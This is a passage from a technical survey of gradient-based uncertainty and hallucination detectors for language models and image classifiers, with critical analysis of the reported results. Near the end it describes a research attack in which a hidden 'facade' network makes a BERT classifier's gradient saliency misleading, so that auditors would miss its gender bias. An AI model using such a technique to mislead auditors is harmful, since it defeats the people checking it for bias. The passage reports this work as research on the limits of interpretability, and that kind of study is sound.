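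Such errors seem to be common on some benchmarks. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) asked 16 models multiple-choice questions, using many versions of each prompt. Wrong answers mostly stayed the same across versions on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, but answers changed far more often on Med-HALT, a medical benchmark. GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, changed its answer to 23 percent of the TruthfulQA questions and 52 percent of the medical ones. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that existing detectors mainly detect whether an answer is consistent rather than whether it is correct.

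This makes it harder to explain SemGrad's relatively good result on TruthfulQA by stability alone. But the SemGrad tests used newer models and free-text answers, and a model may be less consistent when it writes its own answer than when it picks from a list.

### Looking for sharpness in the weights

Liew and colleagues switch from input gradients to parameter gradients to catch stubborn errors. They hypothesise that a model learns true facts from many different contexts, which would put those facts in a flat minimum of the loss, where the weights could change slightly without affecting the answers. A memorised error would sit in a sharp minimum, where a slight change in the weights makes the loss rise steeply.

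Their method, EPGS, works as follows:

1. Generate an answer and find the main name or term in it, such as "Christopher Nolan" in "Inception was directed by Christopher Nolan".
2. Differentiate the negative log-probability of that name with respect to the weights of the last transformer layer. This gives $g_{\text{clean}}$.
3. Add random noise to the question's embeddings and differentiate again, keeping the answer fixed. This gives $g_{\text{noisy}}$.
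4. Combine the two gradients:

$$S = \lVert g_{\text{clean}} \rVert_2 \times \big( 1 - \cos(g_{\text{clean}}, g_{\text{noisy}}) \big)$$

If a clean gradient has a norm of 2 and barely turns under noise, with a cosine of 0.9, the score is 0.2. If the norm is 20 and the cosine is 0.4, the score is 12. Higher scores are meant to indicate errors.

The theory behind EPGS doesn't match this formula. The derivation assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss for the answer being scored, where the clean gradient is zero, so every answer would have a score of zero. In practice, training minimises the average loss over many texts, so the gradient for any one answer is usually not zero. It does shrink as the answer's probability approaches 1, so the first factor of the score partly repeats the output probability.

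For the main test, Liew and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions on which the samples agreed in meaning. The table gives the AUROC for separating the right answers from the wrong ones on these questions. Semantic entropy, one of the six other methods tested, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. The next column gives the best result among the six.

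| Model | Dataset | Semantic entropy | Best other method | EPGS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.687 | 0.698 |
| Llama-2-7B | SQuAD | 0.584 | 0.622 | 0.737 |
| Llama-2-7B | Natural Questions | 0.612 | 0.675 | 0.702 |
| Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.663 | 0.695 | 0.719 |
| Llama-3-8B | SQuAD | 0.592 | 0.664 | 0.782 |
| Llama-3-8B | Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.761 | 0.766 |

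EPGS came first every time, but its lead was large only on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. That lead may depend on the grading method. The table uses BERTScore, which compares an answer with the reference by meaning. When Liew and colleagues instead graded the full datasets by shared words, EPGS was best in only 6 of 12 tests, and it lost on SQuAD with all three models.

The selected questions also don't quite fit the definition, because agreement between samples is not the same as stability under noise. Some differences in confidence must have remained, since semantic entropy scored 0.715 in one test and would have scored close to 0.5 if every remaining answer had been equally consistent. EPGS differentiates the probability of the name, but none of the competing methods used that probability alone, so we can't tell how much of the result comes from it.

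Liew and colleagues also measured sharpness directly for 50 facts and 50 stubborn errors, all with a probability above 0.8. They computed the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which gives the steepest curvature of the loss. On average, it was 2.5 times as large for the errors as for the facts, and its correlation with EPGS was 0.855. However, this curvature depends on the output probability. With two possible answers, it contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0475 at a probability of 0.95 and 0.0196 at 0.98. A difference in confidence this small could therefore make the errors 2.4 times as sharp as the facts.

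### Does the noise do anything?

Liew and colleagues report that performance varies by less than 2 percent as the standard deviation of the noise goes from 0.001 to 1. Their own results for Llama-2-7B on the full SQuAD dataset contradict this:

| Noise | TriviaQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.775 | 0.785 | 0.757 |
| 0.01 | 0.764 | 0.738 | 0.746 |
| 0.1 (default) | 0.763 | 0.692 | 0.695 |
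| 1 | 0.756 | 0.798 | 0.779 |

The AUROC stays within about 2 points only on TriviaQA. It varies by more than 10 points on SQuAD and by more than 8 on Natural Questions, and it doesn't rise or fall steadily with the noise level. The default noise level was the worst of the four on both datasets, so at least the researchers didn't choose it to make their results look better.

*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* calls its noise "tiny" in the lay summary, but at the default level the noise has an L2 norm 8 times that of the embeddings in Llama-2-7B, 14 times in Llama-3-8B and 47 times in Mistral-7B. The derivation relies on a linear approximation, and there is no reason to expect it to hold over such distances. A model that was never trained on embeddings this noisy can probably recover little of the question from them.

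With this much noise, EPGS essentially compares the model's gradient with and without a readable question, much as EGH compares its predictions. But EGH treats a small difference as a sign that the answer may be wrong, while EPGS treats a large one that way. This may be because the noise matters little and most of the signal comes from the size of the clean gradient. In line with this, using a blank prompt instead of noise gave about the same AUROC, between 0.026 lower and 0.008 higher in six tests. Scoring the answers by $\lVert g_{\text{clean}} \rVert_2$ alone would show whether this explanation is right, but the published comparisons don't include that test.

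Liew and colleagues concede that EPGS may flag rare facts, because a model may have memorised these just as it memorised its errors. They consider this acceptable caution in high-stakes uses. But a detector that flags both rare facts and errors is of little help to a user who asks about an obscure drug interaction. The hypothesis also implies that EPGS should miss popular misconceptions, because they appear in many contexts and so should sit in flat minima, as facts do. Yet EPGS reached an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.70 on TruthfulQA, which suggests either that the misconceptions sit in sharper minima than the hypothesis implies or that the score measures something else.

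### Larger gradients for familiar images

In image classification, one well-known method relies on the opposite of the usual reading. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced ODIN, which recognises images unlike the training data. It divides all logits by a temperature $T$, usually 1,000, before the softmax. It then moves every pixel by a small step $e$ in the direction that raises the probability $p_T$ of the top class:

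$$\tilde{x} = x + e \cdot \text{sign}\big( \nabla_x \log p_T(x) \big)$$

This is the worst-case step from the earlier derivation, but with the sign reversed so that it helps the prediction. The log-probability therefore rises by about $e$ times the L1 norm of its gradient:

$$\log p_T(\tilde{x}) \approx \log p_T(x) + e\, \lVert \nabla_x \log p_T(x) \rVert_1$$

Liang, Li and Srikant found that familiar images had larger gradients than images from most of the unfamiliar sets they tried, even when the top probability was the same. The step therefore raises the scores of familiar images more, which makes them easier to tell apart from unfamiliar ones. Here a small gradient is a sign that the image is unfamiliar, not that its label is wrong.

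In one test, a network trained on ten classes of small photographs was shown cropped pictures from another collection. With a cut-off that accepted 95 percent of the familiar images, the top probability alone also accepted 34.7 percent of the unfamiliar ones, while ODIN accepted 4.3 percent. Not all of this improvement comes from the gradient. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the temperature generally helps more than the step. ODIN also needs some unfamiliar images to choose the size of the step, a requirement that *Generalized ODIN* (2020) removes.

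When the unfamiliar images were more like the training data, ODIN hardly helped. Liang, Li and Srikant trained a network on 80 of the 100 classes in a collection and used the other 20 as unfamiliar images. ODIN raised the AUROC only from 0.766 to 0.778.

The temperature also changes which images have large gradients. With two classes, the L1 norm of the log-probability gradient is

$$\frac{1-p_T}{T}\, \lVert \nabla_x (z_1 - z_2) \rVert_1$$

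Suppose (with invented numbers) that a familiar image has a probability of 0.99 and a logit-difference gradient of 20, while an unfamiliar one has 0.70 and 8. At $T = 1$, the familiar image has the smaller norm, 0.2 against 2.4, because its probability is already close to 1. At $T = 1000$, both probabilities are close to 0.5, so the ranking reverses and the familiar image has the larger norm, 0.010 against 0.004.

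This may explain why Novak and colleagues saw the gradient of the class probabilities drop near training images, while ODIN relies on familiar images having larger gradients. At $T = 1$, Liang, Li and Srikant compared only images with equal top probability, which largely removes the effect of saturation. Their results therefore don't show that familiar images have larger gradients when we use ordinary probabilities and compare all images.

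### Should the output depend on this input?

Many of these results make sense if the meaning of a small gradient depends on two things. The first is whether a correct output should depend on the part of the input we differentiate with respect to. A translation should depend on its source and an image label on the pixels, so independence is a bad sign in those cases. Independence is a good sign when the choice is between wordings such as "What is" and "What's", which shouldn't affect the answer. The second is the target, the quantity we differentiate, because a saturated probability has a small gradient even when the output depends heavily on the input.

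ODIN fits this account because the label should depend on the pixels and the high temperature removes the saturation. Bouke's results also fit, since low dependence on the document was a useful warning when the document had to supply the answer and a weaker one when the model could answer from memory.

Translation fits this pattern less well. Dale and colleagues found a low source share in fully detached translations, but Xu and colleagues found a slightly high one in the hallucinations they provoked. The models in the second study depended on the source, but on too few words and on the same ones throughout. Sible and Chiang also treat a large score for a source word as a warning, even though the output in their task clearly ought to depend on the source. Both very small and very large gradients may indicate errors in translation. If so, any single cut-off would miss one kind of error.

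The account does not help detect stubborn errors. A model that confidently answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia relies on the word "Australia" just as a model that answers "Canberra" does. Reversing the sign of the score would flag well-known facts along with the errors. Separating them requires outside information, such as a reference work.

Since this account was put together after the results, it needs a separate test. We could have a model answer questions from documents and compute two scores for each answer, one for the document's tokens and one for the tokens of a fixed instruction. We should use the gradient of the answer's log-odds, to remove saturation, and compare only answers of similar probability. If the account is right, wrong answers will tend to have low scores for the document and high scores for the instruction. The total sensitivity score adds the two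 together, so these signals could cancel out.

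## How does it compare with gradients taken on the model's weights?

The sensitivity score measures how quickly the answer's probability would change if the question changed slightly, whereas a parameter gradient measures how quickly it would change if the model's weights did. Changes to the weights matter because training could have ended at many other sets of weights that fit the training text about equally well. If models with those weights would disagree about an answer, the training text doesn't determine the answer, which is close to what epistemic uncertainty means.

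The standard Bayesian way to measure that disagreement requires a probability distribution over the weights. Liang and colleagues note in their survey that language models have too many weights for this, and that the weights are often inaccessible. A parameter gradient is a substitute that takes little computation, since it describes the effect of small changes to the weights of the one model we have.

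### One backward signal, two gradients

Suppose one layer of a network multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. Let $\delta$ be the derivatives of the target $p$ with respect to the layer's outputs, which backpropagation computes on its way down. The chain rule then gives both gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, p = W^\top \delta, \qquad \nabla_W\, p = \delta\, x^\top$$

The input gradient combines the backward signal $\delta$ with the weights, and the parameter gradient combines it with the inputs. In the toy model, $\delta = p(1-p) = 0.197$. The absolute weights add up to 3.5 and the absolute embedding values to 1.4, so the L1 norms are $0.197 \times 3.5 = 0.688$ for the input gradient and $0.197 \times 1.4 = 0.275$ for the parameter gradient. Because both gradients are proportional to $\delta$, saturation shrinks them by the same factor.

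The two measures differ most for a model that ignores its input. With all four weights at zero, the sensitivity score is zero, but the parameter gradient has an L1 norm of $0.25 \times 1.4 = 0.35$, because a small change to the weights would make the output depend on the question. However, adding 3 to the logit reduces this norm to 0.06 because of saturation.

The link is weaker in a transformer because each layer applies the same weights at every token position. The layer's parameter gradient is therefore a sum of one term per position, and these terms can cancel. Suppose the backward signal is 1 at one position and −1 at another, and the inputs there are (1, 2) and (1, 1). The parameter gradient is (1, 2) − (1, 1) = (0, 1), which has an L1 norm of 1, although the separate terms have L1 norms of 3 and 2. We keep the input gradients at the two positions separate, so they don't cancel.

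The two gradients coincide at the embedding table, whose entries are also weights. The nonzero derivatives with respect to the table are exactly the input gradient if no token occurs twice in the prompt and the model doesn't reuse the table as its output matrix, as some models do. In that case, the sensitivity score is the norm of one part of the full parameter gradient. Methods based on parameter gradients usually use other parts, often the last layer.

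### Why a well-fitted model should have small gradients

The usual argument for parameter gradients starts from training. *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* sets it out as follows. Training tries to make the true answers to a question $x$ as probable as possible on average. If the weights $\theta^*$ are the best possible ones for that question, no small change can improve this average, so its gradient is zero:

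$$\nabla_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*(y \mid x)} \big[ \log p(y \mid x, \theta) \big] \Big|_{\theta = \theta^*} = 0$$

If there is only one right answer $y^*$, the average has a single term, so the gradient of $\log p(y^* \mid x)$ must be zero. A large gradient shows that the model doesn't fit this question well.

In practice, however, we don't know the correct answer $y^*$, so we differentiate the probability of the model's own answer. A model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.99 needs almost no adjustment to keep giving that answer, so its gradient will usually be small. Although the argument rules out a large gradient at a well-learned right answer, a wrong answer can also have a small gradient.

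The argument also fails when several answers are right. Suppose $N$ answers are equally good and a perfect model gives each a probability of $1/N$. The derivatives of one answer's log-probability with respect to the logits have an L1 norm of

$$2\,\Big(1 - \frac{1}{N}\Big)$$

This is 0 for one answer, 1 for two and 1.9 for twenty. The average gradient over all the answers is still zero, because a change that makes "camel" more likely makes the other desert animals less likely. But we only take the gradient for the answer the model gave, so the perfect model looks badly fitted. A guess at the year of the village railway station gets the same 1.9 if its probability is also 0.05. This fits the earlier results, in which ParaGrad beat SemGrad on SciQ and TriviaQA but not on TruthfulQA. It is also why HybridGrad mixes the two.

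Averaging the gradient over many answers doesn't solve the problem either, because the average has to use the true probabilities of the answers, which we don't know. If we use the model's own probabilities instead, the average gradient is zero for every model, good or bad.

### Two losses, opposite directions

Two early studies of image classifiers used parameter gradients to recognise unfamiliar images, with opposite results. In *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Lee and AlRegib found larger gradients for unfamiliar images. In *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, Huang, Geng and Li found larger gradients for familiar images and based their GradNorm method on that finding.

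Both methods have to invent a label, because a new image comes without one. Lee and AlRegib used a "confounding label" that marks every class as present. They reasoned that the network would only have to connect features it already has to this label for a familiar image, but would also have to learn new features for an unfamiliar one. GradNorm uses a label that spreads the probability evenly over the classes. A confident prediction is far from even, so its gradient is large.

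The table shows the effect of the label in an invented example with three classes. The familiar image has logits of 6, 1 and 1, and the unfamiliar one has 1, 0 and 0. The values are sums of the absolute derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits.

| Label | Derivative for class $k$ | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The predicted class | $p_k - 1$ for that class, $p_k$ for the others | 0.03 | 0.85 |
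| Equal shares (GradNorm) | $p_k - 1/C$ | 1.31 | 0.49 |
| Every class present (Lee and AlRegib) | $(\sigma(z_k) - 1)/C$ | 0.18 | 0.42 |

Here $C$ is the number of classes and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Huang, Geng and Li confirmed the reversal between the first two rows on real images. Using the same network and weights, they found that familiar images had larger gradients than unfamiliar ones when the label gave every class an equal share, and smaller gradients when the label was the predicted class.

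The direction of the difference in the third row is less reliable. Subtracting 4 from all three logits of the familiar image leaves its probabilities unchanged but raises its value from 0.18 to 0.67, above the unfamiliar image's. The loss alone therefore doesn't guarantee Lee and AlRegib's result, and the layers below must contribute. Their clearest demonstration used a network trained on handwritten digits, with photographs as the unfamiliar images. The gradient for the first layer's weights is the backward signal multiplied by the pixel values. If black pixels enter the network as zeros, digits on a black background will tend to have smaller gradients than photographs, however certain the network is.

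Lee and AlRegib computed the squared L2 norm of the gradient for each set of weights in the network and trained a small detector on these norms, rather than using a single norm as their score. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the detector recognised pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.998. On TinyImageNet, whose photographs are more like the training data, it reached 0.932, compared with 0.997 for the best competing method.

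Huang, Geng and Li object that the detector was trained on examples from the same unfamiliar collections it was tested on. When they retrained it with random noise in place of those examples, it did worse than GradNorm. With both methods set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, the detector let through 15 percentage points more of the unfamiliar ones than GradNorm did.

GradNorm needs no such training. At the same cut-off, on a network trained on ImageNet, it accepted 54.7 percent of unfamiliar images, while the energy score accepted 71.0 percent. It worked best with the last layer's weights, with an AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.811 for all the weights. Igoe and colleagues showed that the forward pass already supplies everything needed to compute the last-layer version. GradNorm also did worse in larger networks. Its AUROC fell from 0.846 to 0.789 when the researchers tripled a network's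 width without changing its depth, so it may also work less well on language models, which are far larger.

### How much would the answer vary between plausible models?

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, by Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, gives parameter gradients a different justification, which doesn't need a single right answer. It treats the weights as uncertain and estimates how much the answer's probability would vary if we drew them again. Near the trained weights $\theta^*$, the probability is roughly a straight line with slope $g = \nabla_\theta\, p$, so

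$$\mathrm{Var}_\theta(p) \approx g^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\theta)\; g$$

Statisticians call this the *delta method*. The covariance matrix $\mathrm{Cov}(\theta)$ describes how uncertain each weight is and how the uncertainties are related. Nobody can compute it for a model with billions of weights, so Grünefeld and colleagues assume that it is *isotropic*, meaning that all weights are equally uncertain and independent of each other. The variance is then proportional to the squared gradient norm, $\lVert g \rVert_2^2$. They use this norm to estimate epistemic uncertainty and $p(1-p)$ to estimate aleatoric uncertainty.

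This is the earlier calculation for random noise, with the noise on the weights instead of the embeddings. In the toy model, $\lVert g \rVert_2^2$ is 0.021. If each weight has a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance of $p$ is about 0.005, so the answer's probability is 0.73 with a standard deviation of about 0.07.

The aleatoric and epistemic estimates are not fully separate, because both depend on the predicted probability $p$. The gradient $g$ contains the factor $p(1-p)$, so the epistemic estimate contains its square. When adding a constant to the logit raises the toy model's probability from 0.731 to 0.993, the aleatoric estimate falls by a factor of 30 and the epistemic one by a factor of nearly 900. Both estimates will therefore usually be low when a model is confidently wrong.

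### Are all weights equally uncertain?

Grünefeld and colleagues defend the isotropy assumption mainly by criticizing the alternative, which is to estimate the covariance. Developers rarely release their training data, so anyone making that estimate has to use other text. The weights used in processing that text then look well determined, and the rest look uncertain. In one test, they trained a small network to separate concentric rings and estimated the covariance from only the top or the bottom half of the data. The problem is symmetric, but the average uncertainty in the top half was 0.05 times that in the bottom half with one estimate and 19 times with the other. Assuming isotropy gave a ratio of 1.06.

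The result was less dramatic in a test on real text, which used a small language model trained to sort messages into 20 newsgroups. The test messages were ranked by uncertainty. The isotropic ranking had a correlation of 0.979 with the ranking from a covariance estimated on all topics. Estimates from a single topic reached 0.920 to 0.962, and one from a representative sample reached 0.984. The isotropic assumption therefore did better than estimates from a single topic but worse than the one from a representative sample, at least for the 15,380 weights of this classifier's last layer.

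They also argue that the assumption of isotropy becomes more accurate as models grow. The loss of a large network curves steeply in a few directions of weight space and is nearly flat in the rest. To estimate the covariance, researchers invert a matrix of these curvatures after adding a constant to keep the calculation stable. In the flat directions the constant outweighs the curvature, so the result is close to isotropic. But this describes the usual estimate of the covariance more than the covariance itself. The gradient for a particular answer could also lie mostly in the few steep directions, where the argument doesn't apply.

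Rescaling is also a problem for the assumption of isotropy. If we double the weights of one ReLU layer and halve those of the next, the network computes the same outputs (ignoring bias terms). But weights that were equally uncertain are no longer so after the change, so isotropy can't hold for both versions.

On problems small enough to check, the researchers compared the squared gradient norm with the variance over many sampled sets of weights. The rank correlations for classification ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. For the rings problem, the correlation was 0.97 with 12 weights, 0.66 with about 17,000 and 0.87 with about a million. A second comparison, on models with up to 67 million weights, found correlations of at least 0.96, but its reference method also assumed that the weights are independent. The language models in the main experiment are much larger, with roughly one to fifteen billion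 weights.

### What the variance predicts about answers

As reported earlier, the combination of the two estimates reached an average AUROC of 0.63 on TruthfulQA, the best result there. The comparison included semantic entropy, at 0.54, and a method called P(True), at 0.55, which asks the model whether its own answer is correct. The average hides large differences between the four models:

| Model | P(True) | $p(1-p)$ | Squared gradient norm | Last two combined |
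| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Phi-4 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

Adding the gradient helped OLMo and Phi-4, but it slightly hurt the two Llama models, for which the forward pass alone was enough.

On TriviaQA, the squared gradient norm scored 0.52, close to guessing, while P(True) reached 0.69. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that a model can be just as confident in a misremembered fact as in a correct one, so uncertainty and correctness are largely independent on this kind of question. Other studies contradict this. In the SemGrad experiments, plain negative log-likelihood reached 0.84 on TriviaQA, and ParaGrad, which also differentiates with respect to weights, reached 0.85. Semantic entropy scored only 0.55 in Grünefeld and colleagues' tests, far below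 its usual results on this dataset, so something about their set-up, such as the use of compressed models, may have lowered every score.

The choice of target may also matter, because ParaGrad differentiates log-probabilities, which saturate only at the confident end.

The score didn't transfer between models. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the gradient norms of three models and tested it on the fourth, and the results were at or below chance. With a single score as input, such a classifier can only keep the score's ranking or reverse it. Phi-4's result on TruthfulQA was 0.37, which is 1 minus the 0.63 it got when the classifier was trained on Phi-4's own answers. The score still contained information about Phi-4's errors, but the classifier had learned the wrong direction from the other three models.

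Dividing the squared gradient norm by the squared norm of the weights didn't help, and the toy model suggests multiplying the two instead. If we double every embedding and halve every weight, the model behaves exactly as before, but the squared gradient norm becomes 4 times as large and the squared norm of the weights a quarter as large. Their ratio therefore grows by a factor of 16, while their product stays the same.

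The method's clearest advantage is speed. Once the model had answered, the backward pass took 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per question, while P(True) and the entropy methods, which generate further answers, took 3 to 11 seconds. However, $p(1-p)$ needs no backward pass and, on average, predicted errors better than the gradient norm alone.

### Using the gradient's direction

*Grad Detect*, by Kamat, Blake and Werness, avoids the question of whether a large gradient is good or bad by discarding its size. The method trains a separate classifier for each language model:

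1. Put a fixed reply after the question, either an affirming one such as "Sure" or a refusing one such as "Unfortunately".
2. Differentiate the reply's average negative log-probability with respect to one weight matrix in each layer, the one through which the feed-forward network returns its result.
3. Using questions whose outcomes are known, average the gradients for each of three outcomes: the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or didn't answer. This gives a reference gradient per outcome and layer.
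4. For a new question, measure the cosine similarity between its gradient and the references in every layer, and pass these similarities to a small transformer that predicts the outcome.

For a new question, this calculation doesn't use the model's actual answer. Grad Detect can predict whether the model will get a question right because the model always gives its most probable answer. It couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, whereas a gradient of the answer's probability at least differs between the two.

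The experiments tested eleven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on four sets of questions: TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. Another language model labelled the answers right or wrong, and the researchers balanced the two groups so that guessing would be 50 percent accurate. The table shows the range across the eleven models on TriviaQA.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Trained on labels? |
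| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity of the answer | 53–60 | 0.57–0.63 | No |
| Highest softmax probability | 67–73 | 0.73–0.79 | No |
| Semantic entropy | 69–75 | 0.74–0.81 | No |
| Classifier on the last hidden state | 65–71 | 0.69–0.77 | Yes |
| Grad Detect | 73–78 | 0.81–0.86 | Yes |

The paper reports a gain of 3 to 8 percentage points over confidence-based methods. On TriviaQA, its method was 4.6 to 7.2 points more accurate than the softmax probability, depending on the model. The text also gives a lead of 10 to 12 points over semantic entropy, but the paper's results show only 3 to 6.

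Grad Detect was trained on labelled answers and most of its competitors were not, so part of the gain could come from the labels. The classifier on hidden states is the fairer comparison, and Grad Detect beat it by 6 to 10 points. But that classifier did worse than the plain softmax probability for every model, and it used only the last layer, while Grad Detect used all of them. A classifier trained on hidden states from all layers would be a better test of whether the gradients add anything.

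The results are also surprisingly regular. For all eleven models, accuracy on TruthfulQA was 0.3 or 0.4 points lower than on TriviaQA. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so chance alone should shift each model's accuracy by about 1.5 points. The results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

The useful signal seems to be spread through the whole network, and any group of layers recovers most of it. Using only the last five layers, which according to the paper hold over 97 percent of the signal, kept 98 to 99 percent of the accuracy, but using only the first five kept 96 to 97 percent. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the full method took 92 milliseconds per question, compared with 45 for a forward pass alone and 450 for semantic entropy.

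### Choosing between the two

| | Input gradients | Parameter gradients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumption behind reading a small norm as confidence | The right answer stays the same for nearby vectors | The question has one right answer, or all weights are equally uncertain |
| Cost | One backward pass through the whole model, with 20,480 derivatives for a five-token prompt | Almost nothing for the last layer; for all layers, a backward pass with one derivative per weight |
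| Labels | None for the raw score | None for the raw norm; Grad Detect needs labelled answers from each model |
| Known failures | Models that ignore the question; words that should change the answer | Questions with several right answers; scores that reverse direction between models |

Taking gradients on the weights instead of the input does not avoid the main problems of the sensitivity score. Both kinds of gradient miss confident errors, and both partly repeat the output probability when the target is a probability. In the most closely matched comparison, between ParaGrad and SemGrad, the target and answers were the same, and the average AUROCs differed by only 0.002.

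For short factual questions, a last-layer parameter gradient takes less compute than an input gradient, but it should first be shown to measure uncertainty better than the log-probability does. An input gradient is more useful when the answer should come from a supplied document, because we can compute separate scores for the document, the instructions and each word of the question. A parameter gradient adds up the contributions of all the tokens, so it can't show which part of the prompt the answer depends on.

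## Can the gradient show which words the model relied on?

An input gradient gives each word a score for how much the model's output would change if the word's vector changed slightly. This is different from how much the word contributed to the answer. A word can contribute a lot and have a low score, or the reverse, so the highest-scoring words are not necessarily the ones the model relied on.

### Sensitivity is not contribution

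Suppose a film review contains the words "superb" and "masterpiece", and either word alone is enough for a classifier to call the review positive. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 if the words are present and 0 if they are absent, and let

$$z = 12(x_1 + x_2) - 6, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With neither word, the probability of "positive" is 0.0025. With one word it is 0.9975, and with both it is 0.99999998. When both are present, the slope of $p$ with respect to each is about 0.0000002, so each word gets a score of almost zero, even though together they raise the probability from almost 0 to almost 1.

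Deleting one word at a time doesn't reveal this either, because the other word keeps the probability at 0.9975. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero does, giving each word 0.499. Differentiating the logit also works here, with a slope of 12 for each word, because only the softmax is saturated. But saturation can also happen inside the network. If $z = 12\min(1, x_1 + x_2) - 6$ and both words are present, a small change to either one leaves the logit unchanged, so its gradient is zero too.

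The opposite error is also possible. In the toy model, a token can have a large gradient even though it contributes nothing to the logit.

Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines scores as faithful if they predict the effects of a specified set of changes to the input to within a specified tolerance. By this definition, gradients are faithful for tiny changes to the embeddings but can be unfaithful when words are deleted. The paper rejects gradient methods because people who ask which words mattered are asking about larger changes.

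### Saliency maps from random networks

A saliency map that explains what a network has learned should change when the network's trained weights are replaced with random ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomizing the weights layer by layer, starting from the output layer. Maps of the plain gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels changed substantially. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a trained network.

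A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 percent of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Their plain gradient maps again differed clearly from those of properly trained networks.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients had mixed results. After several layers were randomised, their maps of a bird still showed its outline, although the signs of the scores no longer matched the original ones. Both methods multiply by the input, so a pixel whose value is zero always gets a score of zero. The map of a handwritten digit on a black background will therefore look like the digit even if the network has learned nothing.

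*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of such tests depend on the images. It trained two networks on images with more than one object, one to name the shape and the other to name the digit. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave different maps for a random network. The original test is therefore a weak reason to prefer plain gradients to Guided Backpropagation. Passing it shows that a map depends on the weights, which is necessary for a good explanation but far from sufficient.

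### Same predictions, different gradients

We saw earlier that adding the same function to every logit can change the logit gradients arbitrarily without affecting any probability. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, by Srinivas and Fleuret, examines why logit gradients still look meaningful in ordinary networks. They hypothesize that a class's logit also roughly measures how typical an image is of that class. The gradient would then show which changes make an image more typical of that class, which may not be what the network uses to tell classes apart.

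They tested this with networks that classify small photographs into 100 classes. An extra training objective made one network's implicit picture of each class more realistic and another's less realistic. They blanked out the pixels with the smallest logit gradients and measured how much accuracy fell. The network with the more realistic picture had gradients that were better at finding unimportant pixels, although it was less accurate on normal images (72.2 percent against 74.9). Its gradients also found the pixels that were unimportant to a third, ordinary network better than that network's own gradients did. This suggests that a good-looking saliency map can reflect the images more than the network it came from.

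Adding the same function to every logit doesn't change the gradients of the loss, but a tiny, rapid ripple in the loss, like the sine wave in the earlier example, can change them greatly. Srinivas and Fleuret also point out that these gradients are close to zero for confident predictions, so random effects of training can easily dominate them.

In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) showed how a developer could exploit this freedom. They took a BERT classifier and trained a second, smaller network, the facade, to have large gradients for chosen words. They also trained the facade to give every answer the same probability, so that it had no effect on predictions. They then merged the two networks by placing their weights side by side and adding their outputs. The merged model made the same prediction as the original in 99 percent of cases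 when classifying sentiment and 98 percent when judging whether one sentence follows from another.

The facade can do this because its output only has to stay constant across real texts, which are isolated points in the embedding space. The output can be steep at each point and still have nearly the same value at all of them.

The table shows the percentage of texts in which the first word had the highest score when the facade's target was the first word. The gradient score is the absolute value of gradient times input, where the loss uses the model's own prediction as the target.

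| Task | Gradient, original | Gradient, merged | Integrated gradients, original | Integrated gradients, merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | 8.3 | 99.5 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.6 | 98.3 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.5 | 49.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Surgeon or physician | 5.8 | 97.4 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

The manipulation had less effect on integrated gradients, probably because the facade's output hardly changes between the baseline and the text, so its slopes mostly cancel out along the path. But when Wang and colleagues also trained the original sentiment model to have small gradients, the first word ranked highest in 47.8 percent of cases even with integrated gradients.

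The last task in the table is the most worrying. Its classifier read biographies and had learned a strong gender bias from its training data. In the original model, words such as "he" and "her" had gradient scores 15 percent above the average token. After the model was merged with a facade that targeted common function words, their scores were 56 percent below average while accuracy stayed at about 96 percent, so an auditor who relied on gradients would have missed the bias.

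Using the gradient's norm doesn't solve the problem. In another test, an attack replaced tokens in order of gradient norm, largest first, to find out how many replacements would change the prediction. With the first-word facade, the attack usually wasted its first replacement on the first word.

### Questions reduced to one word

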